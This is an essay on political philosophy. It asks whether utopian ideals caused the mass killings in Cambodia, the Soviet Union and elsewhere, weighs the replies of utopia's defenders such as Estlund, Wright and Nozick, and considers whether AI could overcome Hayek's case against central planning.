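The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. By most estimates, between 1.5 and 2.2 million people died, out of a population of almost 8 million. The regime executed a large proportion of them, perhaps around half, and most of the rest died of hunger, disease and overwork.

Utopian aims are easiest to see in the case of the Khmer Rouge. Within days of taking power, they emptied the capital and sent everyone to work on the land. They abolished money, markets and private property, and closed the Buddhist monasteries. Their 1976 plan required three tons of rice per hectare, far more than most fields had ever produced. Local officials who were afraid to report failure sent rice to the state while the people who grew it went hungry.

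War and nationalism mattered too. Five years of civil war and heavy American bombing had ruined the countryside and helped the Khmer Rouge win recruits. The Khmer Rouge killed almost all the ethnic Vietnamese who remained in Cambodia and a large share of the Cham, a Muslim minority. When fighting with Vietnam went badly in 1978, they massacred people in their own eastern districts, suspecting them of disloyalty. Pol Pot and a few colleagues made the main decisions in secret, and for more than two years they did not tell the public that a communist party was in charge.

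A nationalist dictatorship with the same enemies as the Khmer Rouge might well have killed its political rivals and the Vietnamese minority, but it would have had no obvious reason to abolish money or march the sick out of hospitals. Many of the deaths from hunger and exhaustion therefore probably would not have happened without the utopian aim.

### Was Nazism utopian?

Hitler's government envisioned a racially uniform "people's community" with German farms across eastern Europe. Its *Generalplan Ost* was a plan to remove tens of millions of people to make room for settlers. This counts as utopian design, although the society was to be ideal for only one race. Weitz and Cohn both class Nazism as a utopian movement, but people who think a utopia must promise happiness to all mankind will exclude it.

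Whether Nazism counts as utopian does not settle what caused the killing. Without the dream of settling Germans in the east, Germany might not have planned to starve or expel so many Slavs, though German planners also wanted Soviet grain for the war. The murder of about six million Jews depended at least as much on antisemitism as on that dream. The Nazis believed in a Jewish world conspiracy, and Leader Maynard points out that they meant even this killing to protect the state from an enemy, though the enemy was imaginary. A ruler can want to murder supposed enemies without any idea of a perfect society.

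### Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gave a more careful account of what utopian ideas can do. He studied "high modernism", an exaggerated confidence that science can show how to redesign nature and society. He argued that the worst disasters require four conditions together.

1. The state makes its people easier to see and control, for example with land surveys, fixed surnames and population registers.
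2. Its planners believe in high modernism.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to use all its power to carry out their plans.
4. War, revolution or economic collapse has left the public too weak to resist.

Only the second of Scott's conditions involves utopian ideology, which he says was not dangerous "in and of itself". The ideology could encourage useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

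Scott also explains why such plans fail to achieve even their own goals. All work depends on habits and improvisation that no rulebook contains, which is why workers can almost stop a factory by following every rule exactly. He calls this practical skill *mētis*, a Greek word for knowledge that comes only from experience. It resembles Oakeshott's practical knowledge. In colonial Nyasaland, now Malawi, officials ordered farmers in the lower Shire Valley to build earth ridges against soil erosion, and the farmers resisted. Later research found that on sandy soil the ridges caused larger gullies in the rainy season and dried out the ground in the dry season, which encouraged white ants to attack the roots.

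*Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) placed James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* in the tradition of Austrian arguments against central planning. Scott denied that he was making Hayek's case for free markets, since large companies also impose simple plans on complicated places. For example, after the Second World War, a subsidiary of Unilever and the colonial government planned to clear three million acres of Tanganyika to grow peanuts. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had planted, so they gave up. Scott notes that a company's simplifications have to be profitable, which gives it a reason to stop that a dictator may lack.

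### Villages by order in Tanzania

Scott found a utopian project with much less killing in Tanzania, whose mainland became independent in 1961. About 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homes. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in *ujamaa* villages, or socialist cooperatives, with schools, clinics, clean water, tractors and shared fields. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to join.

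But Nyerere was also sure that the peasants did not know what was good for them. In 1970 he gave officials in Dodoma, a dry region that had just had a famine, fourteen months to move everyone into villages. The officials let it be known that only people living in the villages would receive famine relief. In the south, young activists had already set up fifteen communal villages of their own, where people lived much as Nyerere had hoped, and he had praised them. When the government ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested, and in 1968 the ruling party banned their association and seized its property.

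In December 1973 Nyerere made village life compulsory. Planners had spent only a day on each village in Dodoma, and now they had even less time. Officials moved several million people within about three years and sometimes burned houses so that families could not return.

All four of Scott's conditions were present in Tanzania to some degree. Scott calls them necessary for a full disaster, and he counts Tanzania as such a disaster because of the lives disrupted there. But the conditions cannot be enough to cause mass death. Tanzania's government had no large class of enemies to eliminate, and it imported food when harvests failed, whereas China had continued to export grain. Nyerere also seems to have been a milder ruler than Stalin or Mao, which is probably part of the explanation, though an unsatisfying one.

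### Killing as strategy

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino thinks leaders kill because killing seems useful to them. In *Final Solutions*, Valentino (2013) finds that the impulse usually comes from a small group at the top, often without active support from the wider public. In a review with the same title, Gregory Stanton summarises Valentino's view of mass killing as a rational choice by elites who feel threatened and want to gain or keep power.

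Valentino distinguishes communist killings, ethnic killings and killings in campaigns against guerrillas. In these campaigns, an army that cannot find the fighters attacks the villages that feed them. Guatemala's military government massacred Maya villagers for this reason in the early 1980s. It was trying to preserve the existing order, not to build a new society. The strategy was also a poor one, as Leader Maynard notes that it led many Maya to join the guerrillas.

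In the communist cases, though, Valentino's explanation depends on the leaders' utopian aim. Leaders who want to take the land of a hundred million peasants will expect resistance and may use terror to break it. The terror is strategic, but it serves a goal that a less ambitious government would not have.

Leader Maynard disagrees with both sides. He thinks ideology matters in every mass killing but that Popper, Berlin and Arendt looked for it in the wrong place. In his view, killers mostly rely on ordinary ideas about security, taken to extremes. The killers say that their victims are dangerous, guilty of crimes and not really part of the nation, and that killing them is a soldier's duty, will bring great benefits and cannot be avoided. The Ottoman government feared that its Armenian subjects would help Russia in the First World War, although the vast majority did not. Other empires had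 similar fears about minorities but did not try to destroy them. He concludes that the danger alone cannot explain the genocide and that Ottoman leaders' beliefs about Armenians must be part of the explanation.

His account fits Stalin's Great Terror of 1937–38 better than an explanation based only on utopian ideas does. The secret police shot about 700,000 people, mostly as supposed spies, saboteurs and enemies, and the purge badly weakened the Red Army before the German invasion. But utopian doctrine can also affect whom a state sees as a threat. Prosperous peasants, for example, become enemies of the state only if it believes they are obstructing the society it is trying to build.

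The American historian Russell Jacoby argues that nationalism, race and religion drove much of the century's violence. He can point to the First World War, the Armenian genocide, the Holocaust and the massacres that accompanied the partition of India in 1947. This is a good reply to the claim that utopians caused all of the century's mass violence. It explains the Chinese famine less well, because the officials who took the grain and most of the peasants who starved belonged to the same nation.

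### Killing without utopia, and utopia without killing

Colonial wars show that governments can kill on a vast scale without utopian aims. In 1904 the Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled against settlers who were taking their land and cattle. To crush the revolt, the German army drove them into the desert and kept them from the waterholes, and most of the Herero died.

In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The organisers were losing power after a mainly Tutsi rebel army invaded and a peace agreement required them to share the government. They told the public that their Tutsi neighbours were the rebels' accomplices. Calling a Rwanda without Tutsi a utopia would stretch the word to cover almost any extreme aim.

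These cases show that mass killing can occur without a utopian aim, but they leave open whether Mao's famine would have occurred without one.

Many utopians killed nobody. The Shakers, a Christian sect, lived for generations in American villages without private property, marriage or weapons. Robert Owen's followers founded New Harmony in Indiana in 1825, quarrelled about how to run it and gave up within about two years. Anyone who disliked these communities could leave, and their leaders had no army, so they are weak evidence of what utopians would do with a state.

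Social democrats did govern states. Sweden's party began with the Marxist aim of ending capitalism and governed for most of the twentieth century. It won power at elections, gave it up when it lost, and over time settled for taxing and regulating private firms. However, tens of thousands of Swedes were sterilised, many of them under pressure, under laws that social democrats supported. The Swedish case fits Scott's view that high modernism is much less dangerous when citizens can resist it. It also fits Popper's view, because the party kept revising its aim.

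The Soviet Union after Stalin is a harder test, because it remained a one-party dictatorship. In its 1961 programme, the party under Nikita Khrushchev promised to have largely built communism by 1980, a goal as utopian as anything Stalin had announced. Soldiers shot strikers in Novocherkassk the following year, killing about two dozen, but mass terror did not return. When the harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev bought grain from abroad.

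### The part that utopian aims played

Khrushchev's programme shows that even a dictatorship with a utopian aim does not have to commit mass killing. The people who governed after Stalin had lived through his terror, and many had feared for their own lives. They wanted communism, but there were limits to how fast they would pursue it and how much harm they would accept.

Utopian aims led the governments of the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia to choose policies that few others would have considered, such as closing every market in a poor farming country. These aims also gave rulers a reason to continue when people began to die, since they could treat hunger as sabotage or as a sacrifice needed for a better future. The claim that utopian ideas caused mass killing is therefore most convincing for the deaths from forced collectivisation and for much of what happened in Cambodia. It is weaker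 for Stalin's purges and the Holocaust, where fear of imagined enemies could have caused much of the killing by itself, and it fails for Rwanda and the colonial wars.

Even in the strongest cases, many of the deaths had more than one necessary cause. If Mao had not wanted to leap into communism, millions of people who starved would probably have lived. Many of them would also have lived if he had believed Peng Dehuai.

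## What do defenders of utopian thinking reply?

Defenders of utopian thinking can accept that utopian aims helped cause the famines under Stalin and Mao and still think it worthwhile to imagine an ideal society. They differ mainly in how much they concede to the critics. Some agree that nobody should try to build the ideal, while others would still build it in small parts or in many versions. A few reply that the critics have, or need, a utopia of their own.

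### Standards that nobody will meet

The American philosopher David Estlund concedes the most. In *Utopophobia* (2014), he argues that a theory of justice is not defective merely because no society is ever likely to satisfy it. When someone objects that people will never behave as the theory requires, he suggests answering, "I never said they would."

Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But he thinks critics often confuse what people will not do with what they cannot do. He will almost certainly never dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. Government officials could likewise stop giving jobs to their relatives, even if everyone knows that some of them won't. Perhaps no one person could make them all stop, but a principle against nepotism requires only that the officials themselves stop.

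*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) also answers the objection that people are selfish by nature. Estlund imagines a man who dumps his rubbish and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks this is a poor excuse, and would still be one if more people, and eventually all of humanity, gave it too.

Estlund's argument is convincing for laziness and greed, but less so for traits that people value. Suppose a theory of justice required parents to care no more for their own children than for strangers. Most people would reject the theory rather than conclude that parents were unjust. Estlund could agree, since he accepts that a theory is false if it demands more sacrifice than anyone can reasonably ask. But then what justice requires depends partly on what people find hard to give up, even if it doesn't depend on what they are likely to do.

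Estlund separates principles of justice from practical proposals. In one of his examples, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. The professor knows that he would never write it, so he should probably decline, but he is still at fault for not accepting and writing it. Similarly, people may have a duty to set up certain institutions and obey their rules, but if they are going to break the rules, they may do better not to set up the institutions. Estlund thinks impartial people might not need some of the schemes that compensate victims of injustice, because such schemes can encourage selfish thinking, but abolishing them among people as they are could be a disaster.

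He therefore agrees with the critics that pursuing an unlikely ideal can be "wasteful or even disastrous", but he still thinks it is worth knowing what justice is. People value pure mathematics without expecting to use it, and he suggests that understanding justice is part of caring about it properly.

Frazer, in *Utopophobia as a Vocation*, replies that the public pays political philosophers to help citizens think about the choices they face. A fire brigade that only daydreamed about frictionless poles and faster-than-light engines would be neglecting its duty, and so would a profession that designed only unusable ideals. Frazer is willing to suppose that such ideals have some value, but he thinks useful knowledge will usually matter more. He adds that a philosopher's curiosity is no reason for taxpayers to fund the work.

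Frazer calls his position "moderate utopophobia". He would allow utopian theories that could improve practical thinking, and he admits that nobody can tell in advance which ones will, since a theory that seems utopian today may later become the basis of a constitution. He objects only to the whole profession doing nothing else. A department of ten could therefore let one or two people work on hopeless ideals, as long as the others studied something that voters could use. His objection concerns how the profession divides its time, so it does not challenge Estlund's claim about the truth of such theories.

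### Rawls's realistic utopia

Rawls took a position between Estlund and the critics. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he defended a "realistic utopia", following Rousseau in taking people as they are and laws as they might be. Frazer explains that such a society is out of reach for now, but actual human beings could achieve it and so can reasonably hope for it. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Realistic Utopia*, Rawls thought political philosophy might be meaningless unless people sincerely believed that a just and stable democracy was possible.

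William Galston disagrees in *What “realistic utopias” are — and aren’t* (2016). He says that people vary in their capacity for justice, so nobody should expect even the reasonably just society that Rawls described. He also denies that people need to believe in such a society to avoid cynicism. This seems right, since doctors treat patients without expecting an end to disease.

Rawls's ideal is more useful to reformers than Estlund's because they could aim at it. But somebody has to judge what people are capable of, and such judgements have often been wrong. Estlund notes that people typically found the great social achievements incredible before they happened. In 1700, few Europeans would have believed that a country could let every adult vote and remain orderly.

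### Utopias without blueprints

The sociologist Karl Mannheim offered one explanation for these mistakes in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). He observed that ruling groups call an idea utopian when it is impossible only within the order they want to keep. Mannheim used "utopia" for ideas that lead people to break up the existing order, and he feared that people without utopias would lose the will to shape their own history. But he admitted that it is often clear only afterwards which ideas were utopias in his sense and which were idle wishes. This makes his definition more useful to historians than to governments deciding whether to pursue an idea.

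The German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch found utopian longing almost everywhere. *The Principle of Hope* (1954–59) treats daydreams, fairy tales, fashion and architecture as signs that people want a life they do not yet have. Bloch distinguished mere wishing from what he called concrete utopia, hope that fits tendencies already at work in society.

Russell Jacoby counts Bloch among the "iconoclastic" utopians. In *Picture Imperfect* (2005) he contrasts them with blueprint utopians, who plan the future in detail, down to the size of the rooms and the time everyone gets up. The iconoclasts want a very different future but refuse to depict it, and Jacoby connects this refusal with the Jewish ban on images of God. He thinks the usual complaints about regimentation do not apply to them.

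The objection to detailed blueprints applies to Fourier, who scheduled work by the hour, but not to Bloch. But a vague ideal has its own dangers. Marx also refused to describe the future in detail, so when the Bolsheviks took power they had little guidance on how a socialist economy would work. People can also excuse terror without having a blueprint. In the 1930s Bloch defended the Moscow trials, in which Stalin had old comrades condemned on false charges.

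The British sociologist Ruth Levitas is willing to describe alternatives, as long as everyone treats them as provisional. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she uses utopia to criticise society. Suppose a party promises that talented people will rise whatever their parents earned. Levitas would first work out what kind of good society the promise assumes, apparently one that still has well-paid and badly paid jobs. She would then ask what sort of people such a society produces, and how those at the bottom are likely to think of themselves. Finally, she would describe another arrangement, perhaps one with much smaller differences in pay. If someone objected that too few people would then train as surgeons, she would have to revise it.

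Levitas's method avoids Popper's argument that a long plan requires a fixed aim, because she expects the aim to change. This is a drawback for projects such as sewers, which commit a city for decades and require its council to stop revising the plan at some point so that building can begin.

### Wright's real utopias

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1947–2019) wanted designs that people could test. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asks whether an alternative is desirable, viable and achievable. A universal basic income, for example, is desirable if it would make people freer and more equal. It is viable if enough people would keep working to pay for it. It is achievable if some group of voters and organisations could get it adopted and defend it against opponents. Wright kept the questions separate because people often reject a proposal as unworkable when they only mean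 that no party would adopt it at present.

He collected cases where people had already tried something similar. One of the best known is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which the Workers' Party introduced in 1989 after winning the city government. Residents in each of sixteen districts met every year to say what they needed most, such as paved streets, drains or clinics, and to elect delegates. An elected council then divided the money by a formula that gave more to districts with more people and worse services.

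At the height of participatory budgeting, tens of thousands of people took part each year, many of them poor, and the city extended water and sewers to most of the households that lacked them. The economist Sónia Gonçalves (2014) compared Brazilian municipalities between 1990 and 2004 and found that those with participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their money on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died there. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the parties that introduced the assemblies may also have cared more about health and sanitation.

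The assemblies mostly decided on new investment, a small part of the budget, since salaries and existing services took the rest. They also depended on politicians who wanted them. The Workers' Party lost the city in the 2004 election, later mayors gave the assemblies less attention, and the city suspended the process in 2017. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary residents can divide a public budget sensibly, but much weaker evidence that they could run a whole economy this way, which is closer to what Wright hoped for.

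Popper could have approved of the experiment, because the city changed one institution and could see what happened. Unlike Popper, Wright chose which reforms to try by how they fit into a distant ideal of democratic control over the economy. He saw that a sudden break with capitalism would probably make most people poorer for some years, and he doubted that a democratic government could keep their votes that long, so he preferred to build alternatives inside the existing society. This approach is sensible, but it cannot test reforms that work only as a package, like those in the farm example.

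### Nozick's many communities

Robert Nozick (1938–2002), an American libertarian philosopher, thought it was a mistake to look for a single utopia. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), he says that the world he would most like to live in will not be exactly the one someone else would choose. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a framework in which people can try out many ideals side by side.

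Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it and the people who live there. These people have the same power, so those who dislike the world can imagine another and leave. Suppose Ann imagines a world where a thousand servants wait on her. The servants can imagine the same world without Ann and go there instead. She cannot prevent this by imagining servants who love to serve, because, as Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, Nozick does not let people choose one another's preferences.

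Nozick calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would also be stable. He regards stable worlds as utopias because everyone in them thinks they are the best available. A person will have company in a stable world only if the others gain something from having her there. Since people want different things, there will be many stable worlds.

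In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. People can start them, recruit members and leave for others. Nozick's minimal state protects everyone against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but does nothing else. Within it, a community may be as communist, devout or strict as its members like. Missionaries may try to convert their neighbours. People who want to force their ideal on everyone, whom Nozick calls imperialists, may live by it themselves but have to leave others alone.

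People lose nothing by leaving an imaginary world, but they can lose a lot by leaving a real community. Suppose a woman rates her own community at 60 and another at 80, but would lose her house and most of her friends by moving, which she counts as a loss of 30. She will stay, although she likes the other community better. Bader concludes that stability is a sign of utopia only where people can move without loss and nobody is under threat. No real community fully meets those conditions, so people's staying in one is poor evidence that they think it is the best.

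Children are a harder problem, as Nozick admitted, because they did not choose their community and may know of no other. He thought they should somehow learn what alternatives exist, but saw that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a freer one. A state that insists on teaching them does more than protect people from force and fraud, but without that teaching some children will grow up with a right to leave that they can hardly use. The dispute over Amish schooling also raises the question of whether the state should insist.

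Inequality can also break up communities that share their income. Suppose ten people agree to pool their incomes. One earns £100,000 and the others £20,000 each, so everybody receives £28,000. If the high earner leaves, she has £100,000 and the others go back to £20,000. The community lasts only if she cares about equality or cannot afford to leave. The economist Ran Abramitzky found this pattern in Israeli kibbutzim, where educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Kibbutzim had long held nearly everything in common, so members who left took very little with them. The exit costs that undermine Nozick's test therefore helped to keep these egalitarian communities together. Poor people, by contrast, may want to join a community that does not want to admit them.

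Bader adds that the framework can satisfy only people's wishes about their own community. A woman who wants no child anywhere to go hungry cannot get that by joining an association. Nozick has to leave such wishes out, because people's wishes about how others should live conflict. Bader grants that only the minimal state allows every community in principle, but says that many larger states also leave room for utopian experiments. A government that fed every hungry child would have to tax some people who objected, but it could still leave room for monasteries, communes and jazz clubs. According to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas also denies that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state.

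### The critics' own ideals

Hayek thought liberals had suffered from having no utopia. In "The Intellectuals and Socialism" (1949), he argued that so many intellectuals were socialists because they judged a proposal by how well it fitted their general picture of the world, and for about fifty years only socialists had offered them a picture of a future society. Liberals had worked on practical details, and they risked losing their influence with governments if they speculated. In his view, political disputes were mostly about how fast to move towards the socialists' ideal, so almost any half-socialist measure looked like a sensible compromise.

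Hayek concluded that liberals needed "a liberal Utopia" and leaders who would work for it however remote it was, leaving compromises to politicians. He thought free trade could still excite people, but a "reasonable freedom of trade" would not.

Hayek conceded an important point to the defenders of utopia without contradicting his argument about knowledge. He noticed that people who proposed only what was practicable soon found that even this had become politically impossible, because others had changed public opinion. If he was right, a movement that follows Popper's advice and deals only with present evils may lose to one that offers a vision. Hayek also admitted that opponents of planning had not yet adequately explained why methods that worked so well in engineering should fail in society. His call for leaders who would fight for the full realisation of their principles is also risky,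 because a minister who regards every tariff as a betrayal may not listen to the weavers who are losing their jobs.

The American historian Samuel Moyn argues that other liberals of Hayek's time gave up hopes they should have kept. Frame (2024), in a review of Moyn's *Liberalism Against Itself*, quotes the book's first sentence: "Cold War liberalism was a catastrophe—for liberalism." In an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins, *Is Liberalism a Politics of Fear?*, Moyn says that earlier liberals believed in a highest good in life and expected history to bring more freedom. They also learned from Marxists that legal rights are worth little to people who lack the means to use them. In his view, Berlin and others dropped these ideas out of fear of the Soviet Union. They also failed to defend the welfare states that politicians were building at the time, which left liberals poorly prepared when free-market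 politicians later attacked the welfare state.

Stephen Holmes defends the Cold War liberals in his London Review of Books review of Samuel Moyn's *Liberalism against Itself*. He says that the four Moyn discusses at length, including Popper and Berlin, rejected utopia but still thought progress possible, and that they did not oppose the welfare state. He thinks Moyn concedes this when discussing them individually. Holmes also reports Moyn's claim that no liberal philosopher thought of defending cash payments to the poor before Rawls did so in 1971. That claim is wrong if Popper counts as a liberal philosopher, because in Brussels in 1947 he recommended a guaranteed minimum income.

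Holmes draws a further objection from the political theorist Judith Shklar, whom Moyn calls his guide. In *After Utopia* (1957), she criticised Talmon and others for holding philosophers responsible for political disasters. Holmes thinks Moyn does the same when he blames a few liberal essayists for later attacks on welfare. In *Liberalism against itself*, Matthews (2024) also doubts that these essayists had so much influence. He points out that Rawls has dominated academic political philosophy, and that politicians such as Bill Clinton and Tony Blair were closer to optimistic neoliberals than to fearful liberals like Berlin.

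Moyn is more persuasive about these writers' mood than about their policies. Popper's advice to leave happiness to private effort may be good, but it gives voters little to look forward to. Hayek worried about much the same thing in 1949.

### Which objections do these replies answer?

Estlund recommends no attempt to change society, so he largely escapes the objections about coercion, planners' knowledge and inherited practice. Berlin, however, thought a perfect society impossible, not just unlikely, and Estlund is willing to grant that impossibility refutes a standard. Like Dworkin, Estlund can still defend a standard that covers only justice.

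Jacoby's iconoclasts avoid the knowledge objection by claiming to know very little about the future, but Bloch's example shows that they have no good answer to the coercion objection. Levitas answers that objection better. She expects her picture of a better society to change, so nobody needs to silence its critics. Wright has the best reply on knowledge and a fair reply to Burke, because his experiments leave most of the surrounding institutions in place. He has less to say to Berlin about conflicts between values. For example, a resident of Porto Alegre who would rather spend the evening with her family than at a budget meeting has to give up one of them.

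Nozick gives Berlin the best answer, because his framework lets people who rank values differently live in different communities. It also protects communities from one another, but it does much less to protect a child inside a strict one. Its designers need to know few particular facts, as Hayek wanted. Burke would still have objected, because adopting the minimal state would require a country to abolish many laws that developed over generations.

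Hayek's liberal utopia passes his own test of knowledge, but it offers little to people who care more about equality or belonging than about free trade. Moyn argues that liberals who took the dangers of utopia too seriously stopped offering people anything to hope for. He does not refute any of the four objections, but his argument could be true even if all four are sound.

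## Would advanced AI let a planner know enough?

Hayek pictured planners as officials who read reports and wrote orders. An AI system can read far more than any ministry, and some economists think this weakens his case against central planning. Gmeiner (2020) distinguishes command planning, in which the government decides how people use resources, from indicative planning, in which it only steers them with taxes, subsidies and grants. Governments in market economies already use indicative planning, so the dispute about AI is mainly over command planning. But the most developed argument that AI would help the planner starts from a model of a company.

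### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether a company does better when its headquarters owns everything or when local managers own what they work with. One example is a café chain with a headquarters and two managers. Each manager can put effort into her café, for instance by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can put in effort too. No contract can specify all this in advance, so how hard each party works depends on the share it expects when the three divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can expect a larger share, because she could carry on alone if negotiations failed.

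The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each party gets the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. The managers can work with headquarters but not directly with each other.

The result depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could get without headquarters. The second, λ, is the factor by which that value grows when headquarters runs both cafés together.

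Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth £60 when a manager and headquarters have only her café to work with, and α is 0.2, so that she could make £12 of this alone. In a third of all possible orders she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. If she owns the café, she adds £12 in the half of the orders where she arrives before headquarters, and £60 in the sixth where she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. These contribute 12/2 + 60/6, or £16, to her average. If headquarters owns both cafés, she adds nothing when she arrives before it, and the £60 becomes £60 × λ, so the contribution is £10 × λ. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is above 1.6.

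In general, central ownership yields more if λ exceeds 1 + 3α (Proposition 1 of the paper). This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can still be better at a λ of 1.4 if headquarters' efforts matter enough.

So far the model leaves out Hayek's point about local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot pass on. When headquarters is working with only the first manager, owning the second café no longer helps, because neither of them knows how to run it. An hour of the first manager's effort now brings her £10 under central ownership and £16 if she owns her café, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership therefore yields more, which is Proposition 2.

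Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this reasoning but think AI will make its premise false. Software can turn old paper records into searchable data, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no person would have noticed, for instance in card fraud. They argue that, with detailed sales data, Walmart's head office can now know more about local customers than a shopkeeper does.

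If headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge, Proposition 1 applies again instead of Proposition 2. Even then, the managers may do better as owners if running the cafés together adds little.

The paper's third result is that if the cafés are alike and headquarters can track only K of the N cafés, central ownership yields more when λ exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can track 50 cafés and about 1.2 if it can track them all.

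### From companies to countries

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest retailers' share of the market has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.

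Nearly all of this evidence is about older information technology. Large chains also have other advantages, such as the power to demand lower prices from suppliers, so their growth can't be used to measure how much computers contributed. The paper's one example of an AI running a shop is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online business. The business failed to make a profit, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say one can imagine a later version doing much better.

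They also discuss reasons decisions might stay local. People may remain better at handling rare cases, someone on the spot can react faster than a distant controller, and citizens may insist on a human judge. Some of their examples are already dated. They say that a toddler can recognise elephants after a couple of pictures while AI systems typically need many, but this may no longer be true of the best systems. They expected such gaps to shrink.

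The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well decentralise companies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and suppliers, while local managers often follow a manual. If AI gives a café owner the skills of a head office, she may not need to belong to a chain. In the model, this would raise α. At an α of 0.5, λ would have to exceed 2.5 to satisfy Proposition 1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

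Goldfarb adds that AI has spread quickly, with 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024. Both papers mention the prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. That person would make all the company's decisions, but a country could have a great many such companies.

In a footnote, Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" with the leap from the model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. It is a long leap, because the café chain knows what it is trying to increase and can measure it in money, using existing prices for flour, rent and coffee. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, follows the economist Murray Rothbard in arguing that planning inside a company works only where outside markets supply such prices, and adds that AI does not change this. A planner for a whole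 country would have no outside market to consult. The model is therefore a good reason to expect larger companies in some industries, but gives much less support for abolishing the market.

### Is computing power still a problem?

Of Hayek's four claims, AI most weakens the claim that there is too much data for a planner to process. Ordinary computers had already weakened it, and Hayek relied little on it.

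*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to revive a version of this objection with mathematical logic. It claims that economic calculation is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every possible economy and policy goal, whether some allocation of resources would achieve the goal. Even if the proof is sound, a planner needs only fairly good answers for one economy, and companies also operate without solving the general problem.

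*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares planning with markets in simulated economies of 150 industries, scored on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. In the first ten of these economies, the average loss was 0.10 under a computer planner and 0.31 under a simulated market. Adding more arbitrage and hedging to the market reduced its loss only to 0.27.

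Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better. He gave the planner a table showing how much each industry needs from every other, which the firms in the market did not use. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the industries had no firm. He also fixed the planner's score for rights violations at zero. The simulation shows that a computer can plan well when it has the right table. Hayek would have granted this, but he doubted that anyone could fill in the table.

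### Can AI collect what people know?

AI also weakens the claim about local and tacit knowledge, though it is less clear by how much. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending a loan. She senses from his posture and the rhythm of his speech that something is wrong, but she could not list the signs. A system could learn from video of many such meetings, but somebody would need judgement like hers to decide what to record. The essay adds that she notices more because her own reputation is at stake.

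The essay concedes that people once thought no machine could learn to drive, and that self-driving cars now do it well. But it argues that driving is physical, whereas lending depends on understanding people, and that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games". Such claims about AI's performance go out of date quickly. A bank would only need a system that predicts which loans will fail as well as the manager does, even if it doesn't see the customer as she does, and nothing in the essay shows that this is impossible. Better sensors would also make the choice of what to record less important, because the bank could record nearly everything.

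People's motives are a more lasting obstacle. Zou (2025) argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that a comprehensive AI planner would have trouble getting people to report truthfully, and that people would game its measures. A café manager who expects headquarters to copy her knowledge and then cut her pay has a good reason to keep it to herself. AI might catch her by comparing her reports with sales and deliveries, but this would require closer monitoring than many people would accept.

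Some people in the AI industry side with Hayek on this. In July 2026 the company Thinking Machines cited him when it said that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", according to a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek. The company competes with developers of large centralised models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

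### Would AI make the economy easier to predict?

Hayek's third claim was that knowledge goes out of date before it reaches the centre. AI can shorten the delay, since sensors can report a broken machine within a second and a program can revise the plan at once. But a plan also depends on what will happen next, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI will often be unable to predict.

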